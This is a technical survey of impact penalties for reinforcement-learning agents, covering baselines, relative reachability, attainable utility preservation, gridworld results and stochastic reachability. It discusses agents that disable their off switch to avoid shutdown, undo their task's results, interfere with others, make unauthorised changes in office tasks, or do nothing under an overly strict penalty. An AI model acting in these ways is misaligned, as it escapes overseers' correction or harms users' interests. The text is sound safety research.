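# Impact measures in stochastic and partially observable environments

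## Background: how impact penalties work and what was shown for simple environments

An impact measure quantifies how much an artificial agent's action changes its surroundings. Designers usually subtract it from the agent's task reward, so that the agent has a reason to prefer ways of doing the task that leave everything else alone. They hope to prevent side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not require.

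*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. A penalty for breaking vases would not stop the robot from shorting out a socket or damaging a wall. A general penalty on change is attractive because nobody can list every possible kind of damage in advance.

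Language-model agents now cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the agents made changes the user had not authorised. The rate was 12.8% among runs that reached the requested goal, where a check on task success alone would have missed these changes.

### The robot's world as a decision process

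In a simpler version of the example, the robot only has to cross the room, and a vase stands on the straight line to the far door. Most work on impact penalties models this kind of situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A state $s$ fully describes the room, including which square the robot occupies and whether the vase is whole. An action $a$ is a step in some direction, or staying put. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Every step has one certain result on a dry floor, but on a wet floor the robot might slip and break the vase one time in ten when it steps past. A policy $\pi$ is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number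 below 1, and a reward $t$ steps from now is worth $\gamma^t$ times the same reward now.

The value function is the total discounted reward that a policy earns on average from a given state, and the Q-value is the same total when the first action is fixed:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

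Suppose the move that reaches the door earns a reward of 1, the straight route takes four moves, the detour takes six, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The straight route is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and the detour $0.9^5 \approx 0.590$, so an agent that maximises value walks through the vase.

In an MDP the robot always knows the current state, but in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) it receives only an observation, whose probability depends on the new state and the action just taken. If a curtain hides the vase, the robot's only evidence that it broke may be a faint crash. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to planning in POMDPs. The robot acts on a belief state, which is its probability distribution over possible states, given its past actions and observations. For example,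 it might assign probability 0.8 to the vase being whole and 0.2 to it being broken. *An On-Line POMDP Solver for Continuous Observation Spaces* (2020) formally defines a policy as a mapping from beliefs to actions.

### The penalty and what it compares with

Two papers supply most of the formulas and experiments in this area. One is by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*; the other is by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. In the general form of the penalised reward, the agent receives at each step

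$$r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state with which the actual state $s_{t+1}$ is compared, $d$ is the deviation measure that scores the distance between them, and $\lambda \ge 0$ is a weight.

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid an effect. Suppose the weighted penalty is $c$ when the vase breaks on the second move and zero otherwise. The straight route is then worth $0.729 - 0.9c$, so the detour is better once $c$ exceeds about 0.154. A flat ban on irreversible change would also protect the vase, but Krakovna and colleagues observe that it would stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette, however large the reward for the omelette. With a penalty, the agent can still break the eggs if the reward is large enough. A good weight can be hard to find. Designers often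 start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does its job, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the useful range can be so narrow that an agent that did nothing starts causing damage after a single reduction.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, $s'_t = s_0$. Suppose a resident walks in and carries the vase away for good. The room now differs from its starting state, so the robot is penalized although it did nothing, and it can avoid the penalty by blocking the resident's way. An interference incentive is a reason, created by the penalty, to stop events that the agent did not cause. Amodei and colleagues had already predicted that an agent penalized for any distance from the initial state will resist the natural course of events and everyone else's actions.

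The inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the room would be in at time $t$ if the robot had done nothing since the start. The resident would take the vase in that case too, so the robot receives no penalty. If the robot is instead rewarded for rescuing a vase that is about to fall, the vase is broken in the baseline state. After the rescue, the robot is therefore penalized at every step while the vase is whole, and it can end the penalty by smashing the vase. Undoing the intended result of the task to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

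Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, to remove that reason. This baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The penalty compares rescuing the vase with not rescuing it only once, and from the next step on the baseline includes the intact vase. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot sets a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls off the end, it would have fallen even if the robot had skipped its latest action. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, in which a model simulates the future from both the actual and the baseline state, with the robot idle in each, and the penalty compares the two futures.

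Both inaction baselines need an action that counts as doing nothing, but doing nothing can be drastic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

### Measuring the deviation

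Suppose the baseline is settled. A natural way to score the agent's distance from it is to see how hard it would be to get back. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r \le 1$ is a discount factor for reachability. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state that lies three certain steps away has reachability 0.729; a state that no policy can reach has reachability 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, speed stops mattering and $R$ is the highest probability of ever arriving. The unreachability measure is

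$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;s'_t).$$

The penalty is insensitive to the magnitude of side effects. Any irreversible departure from the baseline raises it to its maximum of 1, so a robot that has permanently broken one of a hundred vases has no further reason to spare the rest.

Relative reachability, the alternative in the same paper, averages the losses over all states. Call the states $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and let $L(x)$ be the reachability that state $x$ has lost compared with the baseline:

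$$L(x) = \max\{0,\ R(s'_t;x)-R(s_t;x)\}, \qquad d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{L(x_1)+\dots+L(x_m)}{m}.$$

The maximum with zero means that only decreases count; a gain in one state's reachability cannot pay for a loss in another's.

The paper's appendix works through a small example with two vases, an action that breaks each one, and a task of doing nothing. There are four states: both vases whole ($s_1$), only the second whole ($s_2$), only the first whole ($s_3$) and both broken ($s_4$). With $\gamma_r = 1$, the agent can reach all four states from $s_1$, but only $s_2$ and $s_4$ from $s_2$. Breaking the first vase therefore makes two of the four states unreachable, so $d_{RR}(s_2;s_1) = \tfrac12$. If the baseline is instead $s_3$, where only the second vase is broken, the agent has lost access only to $s_3$, so $d_{RR}(s_2;s_3) = \tfrac14$. With discounting, the first value becomes $\tfrac14(1+\gamma_r)$,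 which tends to $\tfrac12$ as $\gamma_r$ approaches 1.

The same sum gives $d_{RR}(s_4;s_1) = \tfrac34$ for breaking both vases, whereas the unreachability penalty is 1 whether one vase is broken or both. Relative reachability therefore penalizes larger effects more, but the increase shrinks quickly. In a room with many vases, the penalty for breaking $k$ of them is $1 - 2^{-k}$, so the first adds a half, the second a quarter, and the tenth less than a thousandth. This happens because the measure counts combinations of vases, and each breakage halves the number that remain. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which could correct this, but the weights would need a source, such as human feedback.

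Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, goals that the agent is not pursuing but should remain able to pursue. Write $\varnothing$ for doing nothing and $Q_{R_i}$ for the Q-value of the best policy for goal $i$. Then

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

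The agent receives its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the ratio of this penalty to a scaling term. The scaling term is usually the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, and dividing by it keeps the scaled penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The formula has the stepwise inaction baseline built in, since it always compares the action with doing nothing in the current state.

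In the two-vase room, suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the first vase whole, the other does the same for the second vase, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent stays idle, each goal has a value of 10. If it breaks the first vase, the value of that vase's goal falls to 1, the reward for the current step, so the penalty is 9, the scale is 20 and the scaled penalty is $0.45\lambda$. Breaking the second vase afterwards again gives a penalty of 9, but the scale has fallen to 10, so the scaled penalty doubles to $0.9\lambda$. Relative reachability penalized breaking the second vase less than breaking the first, whereas this version of AUP penalizes it more. Both give a higher total penalty for two broken vases than for one, and the idea of "impact" does not determine which treatment of the second vase is right.

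AUP also penalizes both gains and losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals. It includes gains because an agent that disables its off switch can pursue nearly every goal better than an agent that is off, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to disabling the switch. However, as Krakovna and colleagues note, penalizing gains also discourages the agent from making changes that people would welcome.

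The one-step comparison can badly underpenalize an action whose effect comes later. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Its single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on. The penalty for disabling the switch at once is 1, because an agent that idles now could still disable it at the next step. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the paper's default discount of 0.996. Rollouts close most of that gap. Krakovna and colleagues add rollouts to the reachability measures by replacing each value with its discounted average along the idle future, $(1-\gamma)\sum_k \gamma^k V_x(s^{(t)}_{t+k})$, where $V_x$ is the reachability of state $x$ or the value of auxiliary goal $x$.

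### What the gridworlds showed

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in three gridworlds, each of which isolates one fault. A gridworld is a small map of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt, so the task reward gives it no reason to push the dish. In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The agent fails if it then puts the vase back. In the box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes it sideways and can still move it later. After either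 path, the agent can't restore the starting state exactly, because it ends up on the other side of the box.

The agents learned Q-values by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. The table gives the outcomes. "Attainable utility" is the AUP idea applied to the values of states.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi: no interference | Vase: no offsetting | Box: kept out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
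| Unreachability | Starting state | pass | pass | fail |
| Unreachability | Inaction | pass | pass only if undiscounted | fail |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | pass | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | pass | pass only if undiscounted and counting decreases alone | pass |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass |
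| Attainable utility | Starting state | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | pass | unclear if counting decreases alone, otherwise fail | pass |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass |

The choice of baseline explains the failures on sushi and vase, and the choice of deviation measure explains those on the box. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes on sushi only because the starting state is unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's behavior. Undiscounted relative reachability passes on the vase for a better reason. Lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty and leaves the agent nothing to offset.

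Two features of the set-up limit what a pass shows. First, an agent with no penalty already did well on sushi (0.8, where 1 is the best possible) and on the vase (0.98), so those two environments test whether a penalty does harm, and only the box tests whether it helps. Second, for each combination the experimenters tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A pass therefore shows that at least one of the eight weights worked, but a designer without that measure may not find it.

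Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five gridworlds, with 30 auxiliary reward functions drawn at random. AUP with a perfect model for its rollouts passed all five. Switching to the starting-state baseline brought back interference, switching to the inaction baseline brought back offsetting, and penalizing only decreases led the agent to disable its off switch. In the world with the box, five random auxiliary reward functions were enough, even though none of them had anything to do with boxes. Their explanation is that most goals depend on the same things staying possible.

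*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined interference formally and proved one of these results for deterministic environments. Under its definition, an impact term creates an interference incentive if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy does better than the baseline policy, such as staying idle. The paper's own impact term is a bonus for remaining able to reach possible future goals. For a goal that lies $n$ steps from the agent's state and $n'$ steps from the baseline state, the bonus is proportional to $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. Since $\max(n,n')$ is never less than $n'$, no departure from the baseline can raise the bonus, so there is no interference incentive. In a deterministic environment this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, so the proof covers that penalty too.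 The proof relies on $n$ and $n'$ being fixed numbers, which they are only when each action has only one possible result.

The same paper tested the running example, with a vase on the shortest path to the goal. The plain agent broke the vase in every episode, and the agent with the exact bonus never did. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, side effects averaged 0.12 per episode with the vase and 0.22 with the box.

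The paper also shows a weakness in the stepwise baseline, which had passed every test. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. One step later, the baseline includes the open door, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. The inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door, but it also rewards smashing a rescued vase. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is a consequence of completing the task (the rescued vase) or only a step toward it (the open door), and they regard finding a baseline that makes this distinction as an open problem.

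### Properties to preserve

In the sushi, vase and box worlds each action has one certain result and the agent sees the whole grid. An environment-agnostic measure, one that should work across a whole class of environments without redesign, has to keep the following properties when neither condition holds:

- Doing nothing costs nothing. AUP has this by construction, since the penalty for $\varnothing$ is zero in every state. The starting-state baseline lacks it wherever the world changes by itself.
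- No interference: the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop events that it did not cause.
- No offsetting: the penalty gives the agent no reason to undo the intended result of its task. Cleaning up by-products, like the open door, should remain worthwhile.
- Larger or less reversible losses cost more: two broken vases cost more than one, and a box in a corner costs more than a box that someone can still move.

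## Stating what must hold, and in which environments

In 2018 Alexander Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, published a list of sixteen requirements for impact measures. One was that a measure should be environment-agnostic, meaning that it should work in any computable environment, which is roughly any world that a program could simulate, including its chance events. Turner imagined a definition of impact that people and aliens would agree on. He wanted something like empowerment, a quantity from information theory, rather than a penalty derived by hand for one particular gridworld. When he proposed AUP soon afterwards, he ticked this requirement as met, though a tick could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true".

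Nobody can check that tick until "work" has a definite meaning. Empowerment is a good test case, because its proponents also call it universal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of a channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;Y \mid s).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information about the action $A$ in the later reading $Y$, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. Suppose a robot can go through either of two doors. On a dry floor its empowerment is 1 bit. If the floor is wet and the robot slides through the wrong door one time in ten, its empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If the rooms behind the doors give identical sensor readings, its empowerment is zero. The same formula covers both random results and hidden states. A designer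 could turn it into an impact measure by penalizing the agent for any change in its empowerment, compared with doing nothing.

### Three meanings of "works everywhere"

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a class of environments, and let $\theta$ stand for a measure's settings, such as the weight $\lambda$, the auxiliary goals and the time horizon. Write $P(M,\theta)$ for the statement that a named property, such as the absence of interference, holds in environment $M$ with settings $\theta$. A claim of generality could mean any of the following:

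- *A number everywhere:* the formula gives a value for every state and action of every $M$ in $\mathcal{E}$.
- *A property everywhere:* for every $M$ in $\mathcal{E}$ there is some $\theta$ such that $P(M,\theta)$.
- *A property everywhere with the same settings:* there is one $\theta$ such that $P(M,\theta)$ for every $M$ in $\mathcal{E}$.

A formula can give a number in every environment and still be useless. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) notes that if every action leads to a different next state, however slight the difference, empowerment always takes its maximum value. This is usually the case in simulations of continuous control tasks with deterministic dynamics. A robot with eight possible moves would then have 3 bits of empowerment both before and after it broke the vase, and a penalty on changes in empowerment would be zero whatever it broke. Relative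 reachability with the starting-state baseline also gives a number in every finite MDP, yet it led the agent to interfere in the sushi world.

Even the modest claim that an impact measure always gives a number can fail. If an idle agent could achieve none of the auxiliary goals, AUP's usual scaling term is zero and the formula divides by zero. A designer can prevent this by making all auxiliary rewards positive, but the claim should then state that condition.

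Every environment may also have some weight $\lambda$ that secures a property, even though no single weight secures it in all of them. In the room with a straight route of four moves, a detour of six and $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the deviation measure scores a broken vase at ½. If reaching the door earns 10, the straight route through the vase is worth $7.29 - 0.45\lambda$ and the detour about 5.90, so the robot spares the vase only when $\lambda$ is above about 3.1. In another room, reaching the door earns 1, there is no detour, and an egg that the owner is happy to lose lies in the way. Breaking the egg also scores ½, so the robot crosses only if $0.729 - 0.45\lambda$ is positive, which requires $\lambda$ below 1.62. No weight works in both rooms. Rescaling the rewards would fix this pair, but choosing a scale for each room is equivalent to retuning $\lambda$ for each room.

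Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, say that AUP offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for a desired level of safety. Their own method keeps adjusting the weight during use. Empowerment also depends on a chosen setting, the time horizon, which *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) describes as its essential free parameter. With a horizon of one step, a locked door five steps away has no effect on empowerment.

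In the original definition, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets the agent watch the state and adapt as it goes. The two versions are equivalent if every action has one certain result, because watching then teaches the agent nothing. They can differ when results depend on chance, so someone who carries a measure from deterministic to stochastic environments may have to choose between them.

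### A penalty that forbids everything

In the 2018 version of AUP, the task is worth at most 1. In a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced AUP, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01 would meet every requirement on Turner's list except one. Shah explained in a related discussion that if the penalty for every action except doing nothing is greater than the task's maximum value, the agent will provably do nothing.

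This penalty does well even on the strictest meaning of generality. With the same settings in every environment, doing nothing incurs no penalty, the agent has no reason to stop anyone else's actions, and it never has an effect to offset. The penalty does not grow with the damage, and Shah conceded that it arguably fails the requirements about size and irreversibility. He counted them as met because an agent that never acts never chooses the more damaging action. Anyone who disagrees can add a graded measure such as relative reachability to the constant. The penalty then increases with the size of the loss, but the agent still does nothing.

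Turner replied that the constant penalty fails the remaining requirement, "natural kind", which says that the idea behind a measure should be universal, crisply defined and intuitive. Shah answered that "any action that differs from inaction has an impact" is arguably a natural idea too. He found it more natural than AUP's practice of penalizing gains as well as losses, though he asked readers not to take that intuition seriously. He argued that people can debate indefinitely what is natural, but nobody disputes that a penalty that stops all work is bad. Shah's argument is stronger. Turner agreed that "natural kind" was subjective and said he was thinking of adding a requirement. Shah wanted one saying that the agent should still be able to do things.

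AUP itself contained a constant penalty of this kind. The 2018 version measured impact in units of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. When the reference action had no measured impact, every action except doing nothing incurred a penalty of 1.01. This fallback keeps the formula from failing in environments where that happens, but it makes the agent useless there.

In July 2020, Turner added a note to the list saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures, and he referred readers to his later essay series, *Reframing Impact*. The series begins with why people regard some events as a big deal, then covers why capable agents would have reasons to cause catastrophes and how to build agents without those reasons. It still presents an impact measure as a safeguard that should need no assumptions about the agent's objective. Meeting the old list's criteria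 is no longer good evidence that AUP works, though the note doesn't show that AUP fails in any particular environment.

### Ignoring values and staying useful

Turner's list also required a measure to be value-agnostic, meaning that it could be computed without knowing what people care about. He reasoned that an impact measure is most needed when an attempt to teach the agent human values has gone wrong, and a safeguard that relied on the same teaching would fail too.

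Shah doubted that a measure could be independent of values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work, though he said he had not proved this. He gave the example of Go. If people had cared enormously about human superiority at the game, a program that beat the best players would have been a catastrophe, and a value-independent measure could not have identified it as one. Turner answered that most human goals are not like that. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals, whereas people who lose at Go can still switch the program off. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with low objective impact and said he had yet to see one.

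Turner's reply is reasonable for the largest disasters, but it does not help much with ordinary side effects. Suppose two rooms have the same layout, transition probabilities and task reward, but the object in the robot's path is an egg in one room and a family heirloom in the other. Any measure that depends only on the dynamics gives both breakages the same score, so with the same settings the robot behaves identically in both rooms. If there is a short detour, this does little harm, because the robot just walks around the egg unnecessarily. If there is no detour, the robot either crosses neither room or breaks both objects, so no penalty weight gives the owner what they want in both rooms.

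Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the harm is greater. An agent chooses among several reactions, and it is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste. If one reaction yields 1 kilogram of toxic waste and another yields 3 kilograms of oxygen for the same output, the agent prefers the toxic reaction at any positive penalty weight, until the weight is so high that the plant shuts down.

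Lindner and colleagues also explain how a measure that works well in one environment can fail in another. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement eventually changes a great deal, such as next month's weather. The actual future then differs greatly from the baseline future whatever the agent does, and a graded measure behaves much like Shah's constant penalty. If the designer lowers $\lambda$ until the agent moves again, the penalty may no longer deter real damage. They add that this matters most when the environment is sensitive to actions an agent needs for almost any task, such as moving about. Sensitivity to firing a weapon is much less of a problem, because most tasks don't require it.

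"Any computable environment" includes worlds where every useful action is drastic and irreversible. No penalty can deter all drastic actions in those worlds and leave the agent useful, so a sensible claim has to name a smaller class of environments. Within that class, a measure can keep the same form in every environment even if its inputs depend on what people value. For instance, AUP can use one formula throughout while a designer chooses auxiliary goals that reflect what people in a given workplace need. The claim should then include where those goals came from, because a mistake in them can make the safeguard fail.

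### How environments differ

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies side effects by seven properties: severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity, observability, and whether the effect prevents the agent from finishing its task. A side effect is stochastic if it may not occur even when the conditions for it are present. The paper's example is a robot that sometimes slips while pushing a box and scratches the wall in only 20% of those slips. The agent may observe a side effect fully, partially or not at all, and a robot that sees the scratch may still not know that anyone objects to it.

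They also sort ten methods by the side effects that each can handle. Eight handle only deterministic side effects. The other two, relative reachability and the bonus for future tasks, don't have this limit but need the agent to observe the effect. The absence of a restriction is not a guarantee. The classification does not limit the future-task bonus to deterministic side effects, but the proof that the bonus avoids interference covers only deterministic environments.

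To say where an impact measure should work, a designer needs to describe the whole environment. Classifying its side effects is not enough, because a stochastic environment can have deterministic side effects. For example, a robot may always break a vase that it touches, even in a building where doors blow open at random. Four questions cover most of what the designer needs to describe.

- *Are the results of actions random?* On a wet floor, the same step sometimes breaks the vase and sometimes doesn't.
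- *Does the agent see the state?* A curtain may hide the vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues list partial observability as an open problem. If a person reports damage, the agent can attach the report only to a belief, and one belief can collect conflicting reports.
- *Does the environment change while the agent is idle?* A conveyor belt changes it predictably and a gust of wind unpredictably. A measure that copes with the belt may not cope with the wind.
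- *Are other agents present?* If a resident follows a fixed rule, even a random one, the designer can fold their behavior into the transition probabilities. A resident who learns from the robot or responds to its plans is harder to model. Turner described a dilemma here. If the robot pays for everyone's effects, it has a reason to restrain other people, and if it pays only for its own, it has a reason to get other people to break the vase for it.

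The sushi, vase and box worlds cover little of this range. In them, only the belts and the hungry person act on their own, and both are predictable. Passing all three therefore gives no direct evidence of how an impact measure handles wet floors, curtains or residents who adapt.

### A template for a testable claim

A claim that an impact measure works should be specific enough for a critic to know what would refute it. The table gives such a claim for AUP and the property of no interference.

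| Part of the claim | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Formula, baseline and deviation measure | AUP with exact Q-values |
| Environments | An answer to each of the four questions, and any size limit | Finite MDPs with random or certain results; the agent sees the state; the environment may change by itself; other agents follow fixed rules |
| Information | What the designer or agent must know | The true transition probabilities |
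| Settings | Which stay fixed and which may vary | Any $\lambda \ge 0$ and any positive auxiliary rewards |
| Property | A statement that is true or false in each environment | With the task reward set to zero, no policy earns more than staying idle |
| Certainty | On average, with a given probability, or in every run | In every run |
| Usefulness | A minimum level of task performance | With one $\lambda$ for all test rooms, the agent earns on average at least 80% of what the best harmless route earns |
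| Refutation | What would count against the claim | A policy that beats staying idle, or a test room where the agent earns less than 80% |

The no-interference part has a short proof. With no task reward, the agent receives $-\lambda\,\text{Penalty}/\text{Scale}$ at each step. This is never positive, because the penalty is a sum of absolute values and positive auxiliary rewards keep the scale above zero. Staying idle earns zero at every step. Randomness affects which states the agent visits, but the sum of these rewards is never positive, so no policy beats staying idle in any run.

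The same proof holds for Shah's constant penalty, but that penalty fails the usefulness condition because the agent earns nothing in any room. The proof does not show whether AUP meets that condition, which can only be determined by tests in the chosen rooms. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline fails the property itself. In the sushi world, an agent with no task reward does better by pushing the dish off the belt than by letting the person eat it, and that one policy refutes the claim that the property holds.

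## Choosing between expected and worst-case reachability

When actions have random results, the probability of getting back to a state can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A designer then has to decide how a penalty should treat, say, a 10% risk of losing something permanently. In relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues use an expectation, defining reachability as the maximum over all policies of the expected value of $\gamma_r^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps to the target. More cautious definitions exist, but the most cautious one can give no penalty for smashing a vase.

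### What the expectation measures

Discounted reachability combines delay and risk into a single number. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a target that the agent is certain to reach in two steps has reachability 0.81, and so does a target that it reaches in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise can never reach.

The discount also affects which policy counts as best. Suppose a robot can pick up a vase with a one-step grab, which breaks it one time in ten, or with a careful five-step lift, which always works. At $\gamma_r = 0.9$ the grab scores 0.81 and the lift 0.59, so the measure is computed as if the robot will grab. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$ the grab scores 0.89 and the lift 0.95. The lift scores higher once $\gamma_r$ exceeds about 0.974.

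Krakovna and colleagues prove that, as $\gamma_r$ approaches 1, reachability tends to the highest probability of ever reaching the target:

$$\lim_{\gamma_r\to 1}\ \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi}\big] = \max_\pi P(N_\pi<\infty).$$

For a single fixed policy, the proof splits the average into runs that arrive and runs that don't:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N}\big] = P(N<\infty)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N}\mid N<\infty\big] + P(N=\infty)\cdot 0.$$

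For any finite number of steps $n$, $\gamma_r^n$ tends to 1 as $\gamma_r$ tends to 1, so the right-hand side tends to $P(N<\infty)$. The best policy can change with $\gamma_r$, as it does with the grab and the lift, but the maximum score still tends to the highest probability of arriving under any policy. It can't exceed that probability, because $\gamma_r^N$ is never above 1 and so no policy's discounted score exceeds its own probability of arriving. It is also at least the score of the policy most likely to arrive, and that score tends to the highest probability.

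The gridworld experiments with relative reachability did not test this definition on random outcomes. The agents updated their estimates along the shortest paths they had found, a method that is valid only in a deterministic environment, according to the paper. For attainable utility, the update kept the larger of the old and new values. On a wet floor, that rule would keep the value of the luckiest crossing and discard the others.

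There is a good argument for the expectation all the same. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that keeping the initial state reachable limits how much value the agent can lose under the true reward function, which the designer may have failed to write down. A version for random environments takes one line. If true rewards are never negative and $\gamma_r$ equals the task's discount $\gamma$, an agent in state $s$ can always go back to $s_0$ and then act as well as possible, so

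$$V(s) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big]\,V(s_0) = R(s;s_0)\,V(s_0).$$

An expected reachability of 0.9 therefore guarantees at least 90% of the original value on average, whatever the true rewards are. However, according to the same work, irreversible dynamics often make it impossible to keep the initial state reachable.

### Three more cautious definitions

Leave discounting aside, and let $p$ be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the target after a given action.

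- *Probability-one reachability* is 1 if $p = 1$ and 0 otherwise.
- *Worst-case reachability* is 1 if some policy reaches the target even when an imagined opponent, "nature", picks the worst possible result of every action, however improbable. Otherwise it is 0. Nature controls only chance events here; a worst case over facts hidden from the agent is a separate choice.
- *Tail-average reachability* scores a run 1 if it reaches the target and 0 if not, and averages over the worst share $\alpha$ of runs under the best policy. The usual name for such an average is conditional value at risk (CVaR).

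*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) notes that a share of 1 gives back the ordinary expectation, and that the tail average is equivalent to an expectation in a world where nature may distort the transition probabilities. For a target that the agent either reaches or doesn't, the formula is simple:

$$R_\alpha = \max\Big\{0,\ 1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

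Averaging over the worst fifth of runs multiplies the probability of failure by five, up to a maximum of 1.

Probability-one and worst-case reachability differ when the agent can try again. Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 1/2 on each push. The chance that it stays shut through $n$ pushes is $2^{-n}$, which tends to zero, so the room behind it has probability-one reachability 1. Its worst-case reachability is 0 because nature can keep the door shut forever. The tail average is 1 for every $\alpha$, however small, so shrinking $\alpha$ leads to probability-one reachability rather than worst-case reachability.

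### Flowers in the vase

In their later paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of putting flowers in a vase, which is impossible if the vase is broken. Suppose the robot's short route breaks the vase with probability 0.1. If the robot does nothing, the flowers can certainly go in later, so reachability is 1 under every definition. After the short route, expected reachability is 0.9, a loss of 0.1. The worst fifth of runs consists of the 10% in which the vase breaks and another 10% in which it survives, so the tail average is 0.5, a loss of 0.5. In the worst case the vase breaks, so reachability is 0 and the loss is 1.

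Suppose there is also a 0.001 chance per step that something other than the robot, such as a passing truck or a cat, breaks the vase, and that the flower task takes ten steps. Even if the robot has done nothing, the task now succeeds with probability only $0.999^{10} \approx 0.990$. Worst-case reachability is zero whatever the robot does, because the worst case is always one in which the vase breaks.

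| Definition | Short route, no other risk | Smashing, no other risk | Short route, vase may break by itself | Smashing, vase may break by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.1 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.990 |
| Tail average, worst fifth | 0.5 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.950 |
| Probability one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

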